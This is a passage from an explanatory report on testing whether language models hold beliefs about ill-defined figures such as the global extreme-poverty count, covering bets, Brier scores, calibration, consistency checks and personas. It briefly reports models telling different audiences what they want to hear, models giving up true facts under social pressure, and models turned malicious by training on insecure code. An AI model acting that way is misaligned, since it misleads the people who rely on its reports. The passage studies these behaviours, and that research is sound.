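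Testing whether a model's choices shift in order with the figures it states does not require a correct answer. A researcher could ask a model, in separate conversations, what share of each country's population is extremely poor and whether the country should have priority for cash payments. As the stated share rises, the model should recommend priority more often. The same pattern would appear if the model simply favoured countries with low average incomes, so it would help to compare countries with similar average incomes but different stated shares. The order also gives little evidence of which definition the model is using, because many countries will rank in much the same order under either poverty line.

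Predicting one response from others doesn't need a correct answer either, and it can help identify which definition the model is using. The researcher would first infer the model's estimates for many countries from questions that name the $3.00 line, then use them to predict its decisions when the question mentions "extreme poverty" without naming a line. If estimates based on the $2.15 line predict those decisions better, the model is probably acting on the older definition, whichever one it states. The test needs many countries or years, just as Smolin and Wilder needed many patients, because a single world total is too little data to fit an equation to.

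One latent number per country may not be enough to explain a model's responses. If a model says that 700 million people are extremely poor, calls this 10 percent of humanity and sets a budget for 820 million, no single count fits all of these responses, but two counts based on different poverty lines might. Smolin and Wilder found no benefit from a second number, but each of their events had a fixed meaning, such as whether the game had assigned a player the role of werewolf. If a second number improved prediction for an ill-defined quantity, that would suggest the model has a separate belief for each definition.

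### Who decides whether the bet has paid?

A bet on an ill-defined quantity needs a *settlement rule* for deciding who has won. A bet that a patient has kidney disease can be settled without further specification because doctors have tests for it. A bet that more than 800 million people were extremely poor in 2022 needs someone to specify a source, a date and a definition.

Someone who made that bet in early 2025, to be settled by the World Bank's latest figure, would have lost if it closed in May, when the count was 713 million, and won if it closed in July, after the revision to 838 million. A shrewd bettor might have taken the later bet because they expected a higher poverty line, without changing their mind about how anyone lived, so the bet would have measured their belief about the Bank's next publication.

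If the bet leaves out the rule, the model has to guess how it will be settled, so its choice doesn't reveal a purer belief about poverty. Refusing to bet could then be the most sensible response. The rule can even determine whether a pattern of bets is foolish. On Field's view, someone who knows that a claim is indeterminate should have almost no confidence in either the claim or its negation. Such a person might sell two tickets for 10 cents each, one that pays $1 if more than 750 million people were extremely poor in 2024 and another that pays $1 if the number was 750 million or fewer. If the rule requires one ticket to pay, they are certain to lose 80 cents. If a ticket pays only when its claim is true by both the $3.00 line and the old line adjusted for inflation, neither ticket pays, and they keep the 20 cents.

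Bets remain useful for figures that come with a definition. To learn what a model believes about the number of people living below $3.00 a day, a researcher can offer it bets that settle on that count, then bets that settle on the $2.15 count. If the model's choices change as expected given the difference between the two counts, it distinguishes the quantities in action as well as in words. However, no combination of these bets is equivalent to a bet on extreme poverty when that term is left undefined.

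### A high estimate or a generous adviser?

A model that recommends spending $164 billion a year on the extremely poor may believe that there are 820 million of them and that each should receive $200. It could equally believe that there are 700 million and that each should receive about $234. The total is only the product of the number of people and the amount per person, so it can't show whether a model recommends more spending because it cares more about poverty or because it believes more people are extremely poor.

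A researcher can separate generosity from a high count by choosing a decision that they affect differently. Suppose the model has to divide a fixed $100 billion equally among everyone in extreme poverty, without being told how many there are. A count of 820 million gives each person about $122, and a count of 700 million gives each about $143. Greater generosity can't raise these payments, because the total is fixed. If the model also says how much each person should get from the open-ended budget, the researcher can divide each total by the payment per person to find the count it implies. If the two counts are about the same, generosity can't easily explain the agreement.

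Even this doesn't remove values completely, because they can affect which poverty line the model uses. Someone who thinks rich countries owe the poor a great deal has a reason to prefer a higher line, which gives a higher count even if everyone agrees about household consumption. A model that reports more poverty to a charity than to a finance ministry might be telling each what it wants to hear, or choosing a line that suits each one's purpose. Specifying the same line in both conversations would help to distinguish these. If the counts still differ, the model is adjusting its count of the same people to suit the listener. Otherwise, the difference came from the choice of line.

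A researcher can also vary the task to check whether the model believes the World Bank's count or, like the aid official, only accepts it for budgeting. Economists expect a rational person's belief about an event to stay the same when the stakes change. The test works best with the poverty line fixed at $3.00, because a model that believes the count should then use it for a cash programme, a vaccine order and a private forecast. If the line isn't fixed, a change in the figure between tasks is harder to interpret, because someone planning food aid and someone planning schools may have good reasons to count different people as poor.

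## Can calibration count when no answer can be checked?

A model that uses the same poverty count for every task may still have the count wrong. The usual way to check stated probabilities against the world is *calibration*, which is how closely the probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on about 70 of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. The check requires a fact about whether it rained on each day. For a claim about extreme poverty, there is no such fact to check against until someone chooses a definition.

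### Why an honest report does best

The *Brier score* grades a single probability by its squared error:

loss = (p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a forecaster's real credence in a claim is q, but they report p. By their own estimate, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The reported probability doesn't affect the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when p equals q. Someone with a credence of 0.7 therefore expects to lose 0.21 by reporting 0.7, 0.25 by reporting 0.9 and 0.30 by claiming certainty. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if honest reporting minimises the expected loss. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the loss were the plain distance between p and y, the same person would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 by claiming certainty.

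Herrmann and Levinstein describe how experimenters can turn the score into a payment of $1 − (1 − p)² if the claim is true and $1 − p² if it is false. A report of 0.7 then earns 91 cents or 51 cents. This gives people who want the money a reason to be honest. A language model can't receive the money, so a low Brier loss shows that its numbers were good, but the proof above doesn't show that it reported them sincerely.

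A low loss also requires more than calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses as its baseline a system that guesses at random among four options and always states 25 percent confidence. This system is perfectly calibrated, but its expected loss is 0.1875. A system that knew every answer and stated full confidence would have a loss of zero.

### Calibration and belief are separate questions

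The random guesser is perfectly calibrated, yet it has no opinion about any of the questions. A life insurer's table of death rates may also be well calibrated, and nobody thinks the table believes anything. Conversely, a gambler who is certain that his system beats the casino may lose every week. He is terribly calibrated, but his bets leave little doubt about what he believes.

Calibration still has some value as evidence. If a model's probabilities differ a lot from case to case and match how often the events occur, they must carry information about the cases. That helps meet Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion. But calibration doesn't show that the model uses the information for anything except stating the number, so decision tests are needed as well.

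### How well calibrated are current models?

ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest Brier loss, 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest, 0.367, and five of the models did worse than the random guesser. Later models vary too. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of about 98 percent and was right about 82 percent of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was closer to calibrated.

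Models can be far more overconfident about what they will achieve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling. It gave the 87 valid conjectures an average chance of 62 percent and settled nine of them, or 10 percent. Its Brier loss of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have had by saying 50 percent every time. Part of the gap may come from selection, because a list of problems that a model rates highly will include many it has overrated.

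The probabilities were still informative. In about 71 percent of comparisons between a problem the model solved and one it didn't, the solved problem had the higher stated chance. A sincere but overconfident mathematician might show the same pattern, so the poor calibration is little reason to deny that the model had a belief.

In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) tested probabilities and actions together using a variant of chess. Players can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and capturing the royal piece wins. On every turn, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose a move and gave probabilities for where its opponent's royal piece was. When it captured a piece it had rated more than 50 percent likely to be royal, that piece was royal in 1 of 62 cases. Four other configurations, covering three other models, were right in 14 to 50 percent of such cases, though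 with only 8 to 24 captures each.

Captures are an unfavourable sample, since a piece that is easy to take is seldom the hidden royal one. The royal piece's location was also very hard to infer, and none of the predictors that Joshi tried reliably beat spreading the probability evenly over the pieces. But a player who can't tell where the royal piece is should have low confidence. In one game, the model gave 70 percent to one square, 20 percent to another and nothing to a third. It then captured a piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won, because that was the royal piece. Someone who saw only the result would have thought the model knew where the royal piece was.

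Joshi also gave the model single positions outside any game. It returned a properly formed move and set of probabilities 89.3 percent of the time, compared with 60.9 percent in real games. A second model did so 53.6 percent of the time in isolation and 12.4 percent in real games. Testing in isolation therefore overstated how often the models would produce a usable stated belief during play. The comparison did not cover whether the probabilities were better calibrated in isolation.

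Even in mathematics, Khaitan and colleagues had to decide what some of the questions were before they could score the answers. They dropped three conjectures because the wording did not state a clear true-or-false claim, and two more because the model had answered the question as written but not the one its authors intended. In one of those two, the wording let a constant be zero, which made the equation trivial. Counting both answers as successes would have raised the total from nine to eleven.

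### One probability, two scores

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to "more than 800 million people were extremely poor in 2022". The World Bank's count before its 2025 revision was 713 million, which makes the claim false and the model's Brier loss 0.7² = 0.49. The later count was 838 million, which makes the claim true and the loss 0.3² = 0.09.

As with a bet that has no settlement rule, the model has to guess how the judge will decide. Let r be the probability that the judge uses the later count, a the probability of the claim by that count, and b its probability by the earlier one. The report with the lowest expected loss is

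p = ra + (1 − r)b.

A model that is almost sure of both counts might have a = 0.98 and b = 0.02. If it assigns a 70 percent chance to the judge using the later count, it should report 0.69. Another model might be certain that the judge will use the later count but unsure what that count is, and also report 0.69. Both would receive the same score, even though the first model is uncertain about the judge and the second about poverty.

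Asking many such questions doesn't help. Over a hundred of them, the first model would look well calibrated if judges chose the later definition about 70 percent of the time, so its calibration would mostly measure how well it predicted how often judges choose that definition.

The score also penalises someone who follows Field and gives 0.05 both to "more than 800 million" and to "800 million or fewer". Whichever count the judge uses, one claim is true and the other false, so the total loss is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Answering 0.5 to both would reduce it to 0.50. The proof that honest reporting minimises expected loss assumes that the forecaster's credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1, but here they add up to 0.1.

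### Scoring each definition separately

The simplest fix is to put the definition in the question. A researcher can ask for the probability that more than 800 million people lived below $3.00 a day in 2022, ask again for the $2.15 line, and score each answer against the count for that line. The model that is almost sure of both counts then receives a penalty of only 0.0004 on each question, whereas its answer of 0.69 when no line was specified could have received a penalty of 0.48.

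This rewards knowledge of each count. Like the decision tests, it requires questions about many countries or years. The outcomes would be the World Bank's estimates, which the Bank keeps revising.

A lookup table of the Bank's published figures would get a nearly perfect score. Researchers can rule out simple memory by asking about figures that the Bank released after the model's training ended, without giving the model web access. A good score would then show that the model can estimate poverty under a named poverty line, but the unqualified claim would still have no score.

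### Borrowing a record from questions with answers

If a model is well calibrated about populations, birth rates and school enrolment, perhaps people should trust its probabilities about poverty too. Dixon (2026) develops a version of this idea in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*. In his example, a model reading a patient's record gives a probability of 0.45 to the words "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". Both phrases mean the case is urgent, so the probability of urgent language is 0.60. Comparison with other cases where the right probability is known might then correct this to 0.51.

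Dixon would use the corrected figure only for the kinds of cases used to validate the method. In other cases, he would have the system abstain, seek more evidence or ask for human review. This restriction matters here because validation requires a declared set of possible answers, and an unqualified question about poverty doesn't have one. Dixon also disclaims any access to a model's "true belief".

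There is evidence that calibration varies with the kind of question. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and the wording of well-known books. It was slightly underconfident about unknowable matters such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Several better models were also underconfident on these questions, stating 25 percent confidence but guessing right more often than that.

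*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) offers a closer comparison, using models that score educational assessments. When the human annotators were unanimous, the average gap between Claude Haiku's confidence and its accuracy was about 5 percentage points. When they split two to one, it was about 21 points. The scoring may explain part of this increase, because the study counted the majority's label as correct even though a model may have been right to be unsure about a disputed case. Either way, a good record on clear cases can't show how reliable a model's confidence is on disputed ones.

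A system can also become well calibrated without any change in what its model believes. If the model is right 60 percent of the time when it states 90 percent, an outside program can replace every 90 with 60. Users then see calibrated numbers from an unchanged model.

### Matching the spread of opinion

When experts disagree, researchers often treat the majority's answer as the truth. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that measuring calibration against the majority makes little sense when the disagreement is inherent in the task. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small artificial example, in which annotators agree about two groups of cases and split 70 to 30 about a third. A standard correction, fitted to the majority's labels, reduced a classifier's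 calibration error against those labels from 3.25 to 1.11 percent, but raised its error against labels drawn from the full range of opinion from 6.26 to 9.64 percent. The majority label for the third group was always the same, so the correction pushed the classifier towards certainty on cases that divided the annotators.

Tao and colleagues instead fit the correction to the full spread of labels. If 70 percent of annotators call a mark on the skin malignant, the target is 0.7. This is sensible for a system meant to warn a doctor that colleagues might disagree.

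Applied to poverty, the method would reward a probability of 0.7 for "more than 800 million people were extremely poor in 2022" if 70 percent of economists accepted the claim. A model could earn that reward by correctly predicting a survey of economists. Its 0.7 would then be a belief about what economists accept, whether it knew both counts exactly and had no view about which poverty line is right, or firmly preferred the line that most economists reject.

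Current models don't usually reproduce the spread of human opinion by default. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared how 25 models and groups of people would act in various situations. When people were split about evenly, many models almost always chose the same action. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) found that models' judgements of likelihood almost never varied as much as people's, and raising the temperature did not fix this. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), no model's stated confidence tracked how much human raters disagreed about the politeness of a request.

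A match can also be an accident. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compared the spread of opinion that OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct stated with survey answers from 66 countries and regions. The match for Mongolia was the second closest, although the model had probably seen little text from there. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, so a system that knew nothing about Mongolia and gave every option the same probability would also have matched them well.

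### Checking forecasts against one another

Forecasts about distant events raise a similar difficulty, since nobody can score them yet. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed looking for sets of answers that can't all be right. If a model gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage. A lower figure proves that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but not which one, and passing the check doesn't prove that either is right.

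The method assumes that the right answer is "unknown (but it exists)". That assumption fails for an unqualified poverty claim, where a broken rule may only reflect a switch from one poverty line to another.

One of Fluri and colleagues' experiments suggests a way around this. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, a question on which reasonable people disagree. They then made each suspect's record better or worse. In 78 cases, the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. That pattern is wrong by almost any standard for granting bail, so the researchers didn't have to choose one. For poverty, a researcher could describe two countries with equal populations and prices, in which everyone in the first consumes less than their counterpart in the second. The first country then has at least as many extremely poor people under any fixed consumption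 line, so a model that gave it a lower number would be wrong whichever line it used.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether inconsistency predicts inaccuracy. They used ten consistency rules and measured violations by the profit from a Dutch book against the model. One rule is that the probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability of both. Among the models of that time, violations of this rule correlated with Brier loss at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the second set the models that broke this rule more were, if anything, more accurate.

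Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a similar link in 15 newer models that forecast stock returns. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 to the two combined, although the first two add up to 0.7833. A trader who bets a third of a unit on each of the three is sure to gain about 0.011. The models' rankings by guaranteed profit and by Brier loss were close, with a correlation of 0.91. But the profits differed by a factor of about 100 between the best and worst models, while the Brier losses ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

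These correlations compare models with one another, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. They don't show that a given model's forecasts are accurate because they are consistent, let alone that the model believes them. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50 percent to everything passes three of their ten checks. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent, and whose probabilities are still perfectly coherent.

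Software can also impose consistency afterwards. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) moved the probabilities from a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 to nearby values that broke no rules. This removed every violation but reduced the Brier loss by only 2.8 percent. A language model asked to reconcile the forecasts without special training also removed every violation, but the loss rose by 4.0 percent. A third model, trained to reread the forecaster's reasoning, reduced the loss by 9.3 percent, although some violations remained. When that model wasn't given the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7 percent. Most of the gain therefore depended on what the forecaster had written about the evidence, which the rules of probability can't supply.

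### Scoring answers against other people's answers

In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed a method that needs no correct answer at all, the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. A respondent who gives answer k receives

score = ln(xₖ / yₖ) + α Σ xⱼ ln(zⱼ / xⱼ).

Here xₖ is the share of people who gave answer k, yₖ is an average (the geometric mean) of the shares that everyone predicted for it, zⱼ is the respondent's own prediction for answer j, and α is a positive weight. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and the second rewards accurate predictions.

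Suppose 60 percent of economists say that more than 800 million people were extremely poor in 2022, and 40 percent say there were fewer, though everyone had predicted an even split. The first group scores ln(60/50) = 0.18 for its answer and the second scores ln(40/50) = −0.22. This scoring rule favours honesty because people's own views are evidence about what others think. Economists who accept the $3.00 line usually expect more of their colleagues to accept it than its opponents do. They should therefore expect their own view to be more common than the group as a whole predicts, and so to earn the higher score, which can be true even of a minority view.

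The method suits questions without an agreed answer, but its guarantee holds only under certain conditions. According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies Prelec's score to language models, the guarantee can fail with only three respondents. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a weakness of the related *peer prediction* methods, which reward an answer for how well it predicts someone else's. If everyone else is honest, no respondent gains by being dishonest, but other patterns of answering are also stable in this way, and respondents who all give uninformative answers can score at least as well as honest ones.

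*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train models. A participant's answer scores higher the better it helps an expert predict the other participants' answers. The paper proves that no participant gains by being dishonest while the others are honest. But models that learned from the same newspapers could score well by giving a poverty figure they had all memorised, because each model's answer would help predict the others.

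The proofs assume that respondents already have their own answers and show that they have reason to report them, so the proofs can't establish that a model has an answer. Someone who used the truth serum on a single model would also need other respondents. The obvious source is more conversations with the same model, but it's unclear whether a hundred conversations would count as a hundred respondents or as one respondent answering a hundred times.

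## Does the belief belong to the model, a persona or one conversation?

A hundred conversations with one model could count as one respondent or a hundred, depending on what holds the belief. Suppose a model puts the number of extremely poor people at 700 million in one conversation and 820 million in another. If the trained model holds the belief, it has contradicted itself. If each conversation has its own believer, two believers disagree, as two economists might. If the believer is a character that the model plays, it has contradicted itself only if the same character appeared in both conversations.

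### The weights, the hardware and the conversation

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the term *quasi-belief* to avoid having to settle whether models really believe things. A system has a quasi-belief if an observer can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the size of the flat. Chalmers then asks what has the quasi-beliefs that people notice when they talk to a chatbot.

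*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) lists Chalmers's three reasons for rejecting the obvious candidate, the model itself (the trained weights and the function they define). First, a model is an abstract object that need never run. Second, it doesn't change during a conversation, but whatever the user is talking to does. Third, its behaviour differs so much between contexts that no coherent set of beliefs fits all of it.

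The last reason is weaker for some beliefs than for others. A model will say that Paris is in France in nearly every conversation, so attributing that belief to the weights does little harm. The unqualified poverty figure is much more likely to vary from one conversation to another.

Hardware is a poor candidate for the holder of the belief, because a company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip handles many people's conversations at once. A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs in one conversation, regardless of which machines run it. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares it to an online shopping cart, which is real and lasting although no single computer runs it.

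Some services also switch models mid-conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. Chalmers therefore settles on the *thread*, a series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation so far from the previous one.

Beckmann and Butlin think a switch of models brings in a new mind. A model stores activations for each token it reads or writes and uses them to produce later tokens. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the line began and shaped the words before the rhyme. A different model that took over halfway through the line would receive the words but not the stored plan, and might end on "habit". Similarly, a model might have been using the $2.15 poverty line without naming it. Its replacement would receive only the words "about 700 million" and could use $3.00 from then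 on.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all these candidates. He thinks the model's successive steps share too little besides the transcript for any believer to last through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored activations carry far more information than the transcript does. In Llama 3 70B, a prediction made after 100 tokens draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions.

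### The characters a model plays

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a character. The conversation begins with hidden text that describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues as such an assistant would. On this view, the character can appear to have beliefs, but the system that produces it has none, "not even simulated versions".

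Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and which says that France are the champions. They explain what looks like an honest mistake as the model playing a well-informed person from 2018, when France won. On their account, a reply of "about 700 million" might be what a well-informed assistant would have said before June 2025.

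Shanahan has since become more open to literal talk of belief. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he argues that such talk becomes more legitimate as systems gain ways to consult the world. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) gives the example of a simple chatbot that can't check whether a pot is full of water. A model with web access can at least look up the World Bank's latest count.

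In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) uses role play as an objection to Chalmers. A model's quasi-beliefs invert instantly when a user tells it to act as a villain, and Congdon doubts that anything so easily displaced is worth calling a psychological state.

Beckmann and Butlin would distinguish a role from a *persona*, a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that a model can return to in many conversations. The helpful assistant is one such persona. Another appeared when researchers trained models on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and the models became malicious on unrelated subjects too. Roles seem shallower, because in experiments that Beckmann and Butlin cite, models played historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of truth stayed largely intact. A model playing a villain on request may therefore still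 have the assistant's beliefs.

They also tested how a persona persists. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had started presenting itself as conscious, then altered its stored activations for its earlier replies without changing the text. When asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the altered model always called itself a "language model". This was a small experiment on one model, but it suggests that a persona persists partly through stored activations and not only through the text.

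Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether a persona is a new mind in each conversation or one mind shared by all of a model's conversations. A shared mind can hold contradictory beliefs when two users tell it incompatible news. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences. The comparison applies to the answers of 700 million and 820 million only if something in the two conversations explains the difference, such as one user mentioning the new poverty line.

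### How much depends on one passage of reasoning?

Smolin and Wilder found that a single number could predict a capable model's responses to many prompts about a case. They also asked how far that number belongs to the model and how far to one conversation, using Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each case, such as a game of Werewolf, the model wrote five separate passages of reasoning about how likely the event was, without being told to commit to a number. The researchers then continued each passage five times, asking for a probability each time. With 30 cases in each domain, this gave 750 answers per model per domain.

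They measured how strongly the answers clustered by passage with the *intraclass correlation*:

intraclass correlation = variance between passages / (variance between passages + variance within passages).

It is 1 if answers differ only between passages, never after the same passage, and 0 if the passage doesn't help predict the answer. Smolin and Wilder typically found about 0.5, so differences between passages accounted for roughly half of the variance in a model's answers about one case. If those answers had an overall standard deviation of 10 percentage points, answers that followed the same passage would still have a standard deviation of about 7 points.

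This doesn't mean that half of the belief belongs to the conversation, because the intraclass correlation leaves out whatever the passages have in common. It would be the same whether the answers ranged from 29 to 31 percent or from 10 to 60. Smolin and Wilder therefore also tried to predict a model's responses after one passage from its responses after another. These predictions usually kept much of their accuracy, but predictions were generally better, sometimes substantially, when both sets of responses followed the same passage.

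"The model believes this patient is 30 percent likely to be ill" can be a fair summary of what many runs have in common, but one answer is weak evidence for it. A researcher would need to sample several passages and report how much their averages differ. Both models were also much less capable than the strongest available, and more capable ones might reach the same estimate more reliably.

For an ill-defined quantity, the passages may also use different definitions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model reasons five times about how many people are extremely poor. Three passages use the $3.00 poverty line and lead to answers around 820 million, and two use $2.15 and lead to answers around 700 million. If the answers after each passage have a standard deviation of 20 million, the intraclass correlation is about 0.9. Each conversation would seem to have its own belief about the number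 of poor people, even though the passages differed only in the meaning of "extremely poor". If the correlation fell to near zero when the researcher specified the line, that would confirm that the definition caused the difference.

### Do unstated choices last?

When a model adopts a definition without stating it, it makes a hidden choice, and there is evidence that models don't stick to such choices reliably. Shanahan and colleagues describe a game of 20 questions in which a chatbot claims to have thought of an object. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start.

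In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned this into an experiment. One model secretly chose one of ten numbers or ten named things, and another asked it yes-or-no questions. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which item it had chosen, so the question never entered the game. The table shows how often the choice changed from turn to turn, and how often another model judged that the answers openly contradicted one another.

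| Model | Turns with a changed choice (numbers / things) | Games with a contradiction (numbers / things) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% / 23% | 0% / 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% / 11% | 43% / 0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38% / 38% | 81% / 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% / 12% | 0% / 3% |

The hidden number changed at least once in nearly every game. GPT-4o never contradicted itself, yet its hidden number changed on more than 40 percent of turns. Training could also improve one kind of consistency without the other. When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B to keep its initial probabilities for the ten numbers, its choice changed on 14 percent of turns, down from 37 percent, but it still contradicted itself in every game.

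These models are old, and a secret number is harder to keep than a fact because nothing in the training text favours one number over another. The training text does support a model's count for a named poverty line, but it may not support the model's unstated choice of line. If a model says "about 700 million" and the user then asks which line it used, it may only then pick a line that fits the figure. A researcher could check by generating the reply about the line many times. If some replies give $2.15 and others give another line, the model probably hadn't settled on a definition when it gave the figure. Writing the definition into the conversation largely avoids the problem, since the model can then read it.

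### Drift when a model reads its own answers

A model may stick to a claim only because it has already made it. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, call a trait *reflective* if it mirrors the model's earlier behaviour in the conversation, and *stationary* if it stays the same throughout. They found that truthfulness could be either, depending on the context.

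In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their own previous answers in context. Those answers add no information about the world, so if a model gives option A a probability of 60 percent now, its probability for A several answers later should still be 60 percent on average, over all the answers it might give in between. Mathematicians call this the *martingale property*.

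The models violated it at first. In an example with Llama, the average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. The drift shrank when the researchers began the sequence with five answers the model had given independently, and also when they trained the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones.

Kim and colleagues' results give reason to doubt their suggestion that the settled probabilities are the model's true belief, which it can't reach immediately. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78 percent of the time when asked directly, but only 50 percent when the researchers took its answer from a long sequence that didn't start with five independent answers. When the sequence did start with them, accuracy returned to 78 percent. A model can evidently settle on a worse answer than its first, and Kim and colleagues note that stability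 doesn't guarantee calibration. So if a model gives the same poverty count ten times in one conversation, the last nine answers add little evidence that it believed the count beforehand.

### Talking a model out of what it knows

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether any of a model's beliefs hold up under pressure in conversation. They chose five facts that people rarely give up: that 2 + 2 = 4, the Earth is round, evolution is true, the Moon landings happened and Madrid is the capital of Spain. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. For each fact, they put each model through the same 20 turns of pressure five times. The pressure included appeals to friendship and trust, and arguments that a model can't really know anything because its convictions are only statistical products of its training.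 None of the turns offered evidence against the fact itself.

Every model endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement at least once. DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 agreed that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to be vulnerable and take a risk. The newer models generally resisted such appeals for longer, but they too eventually gave way to arguments that they lacked real knowledge.

Sokol and colleagues applied a severe standard. They recorded a failure at a turn if the model gave way in any of the five runs, and they don't report how often it did. They did not test people on the same dialogues, and they acknowledge that a model might have been going along with the user without marking its answer as pretence. They also observe that no model, when it gave way, stood by the fact while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument, but a model that did so wouldn't have been counted as giving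 way.

The meaning of such a reversal depends on what holds the belief. If the model does, the belief has probably not changed, because the weights are the same afterwards and the next user to ask about the Earth will normally be told that it is round. If the belief belongs to the one conversation, the reversal may be a change of belief or only a change in what is said. Activations could help to distinguish these, but *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* also reports that pushing activations in the same direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

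With poverty, it can also be reasonable for a model to change its figure when a user disagrees. A user might persuade a model to raise its figure from 820 million to 1.2 billion by arguing that hunger and missed schooling matter more than consumption. The model would then have accepted a different definition of poverty, without necessarily changing its mind about how people live.

### An economist's figure and a campaigner's

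Developers can produce the same difference without any argument by giving a model different roles. Suppose it says 820 million as an economist's assistant and 1.2 billion as a campaigner's. These figures are close to the Bank's count of people living on less than $3.00 a day and the United Nations' count of people in acute poverty. One person who worked for both employers might also give both answers, because each employer uses the term in its own way, so the two figures don't have to come from two different believers.

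When a model gives a charity and a finance ministry different counts, a researcher can name the same poverty line in both roles to check whether only the definition differs. Naming the line also helps when the figure changes during a conversation. If a user presents a new survey showing that poor households consume less than the World Bank had thought, a model that believes the survey should raise its counts for both $2.15 and $3.00. If the user argues instead that $2.15 is too low a standard, the figure the model gives when no line is named may rise, but its count for each line should not change.

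The campaigner's assistant might also be reporting what campaigners say, as a press officer does, without believing it. The wording of the reply is weak evidence either way, because people often leave out "according to the World Bank" when they repeat its figures, and a model that learned from their writing may do the same. A researcher could learn more by telling the model that the Bank mistakenly left 50 million people out of its count for the $3.00 line and hasn't yet corrected it. If the model believed the count and accepts the correction, it should now put the number at about 870 million. If it was only reporting the Bank's figure, it should still give 820 million, because that is what the Bank publishes.

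The researcher can also reverse the test by describing a misprint in which the Bank's website shows 920 million, although the Bank's data haven't changed. The model should then change its report of what the website shows but not its belief about the number of people. In both tests it helps to ask, in separate conversations, what the Bank publishes and how many people live below the line. A model that distinguishes the two will give different numbers. If it gives the published figure both times, even after accepting that the figure is wrong, its answer about the number of people is probably just another report of what the Bank publishes.

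## What do these tests show for particular social quantities?

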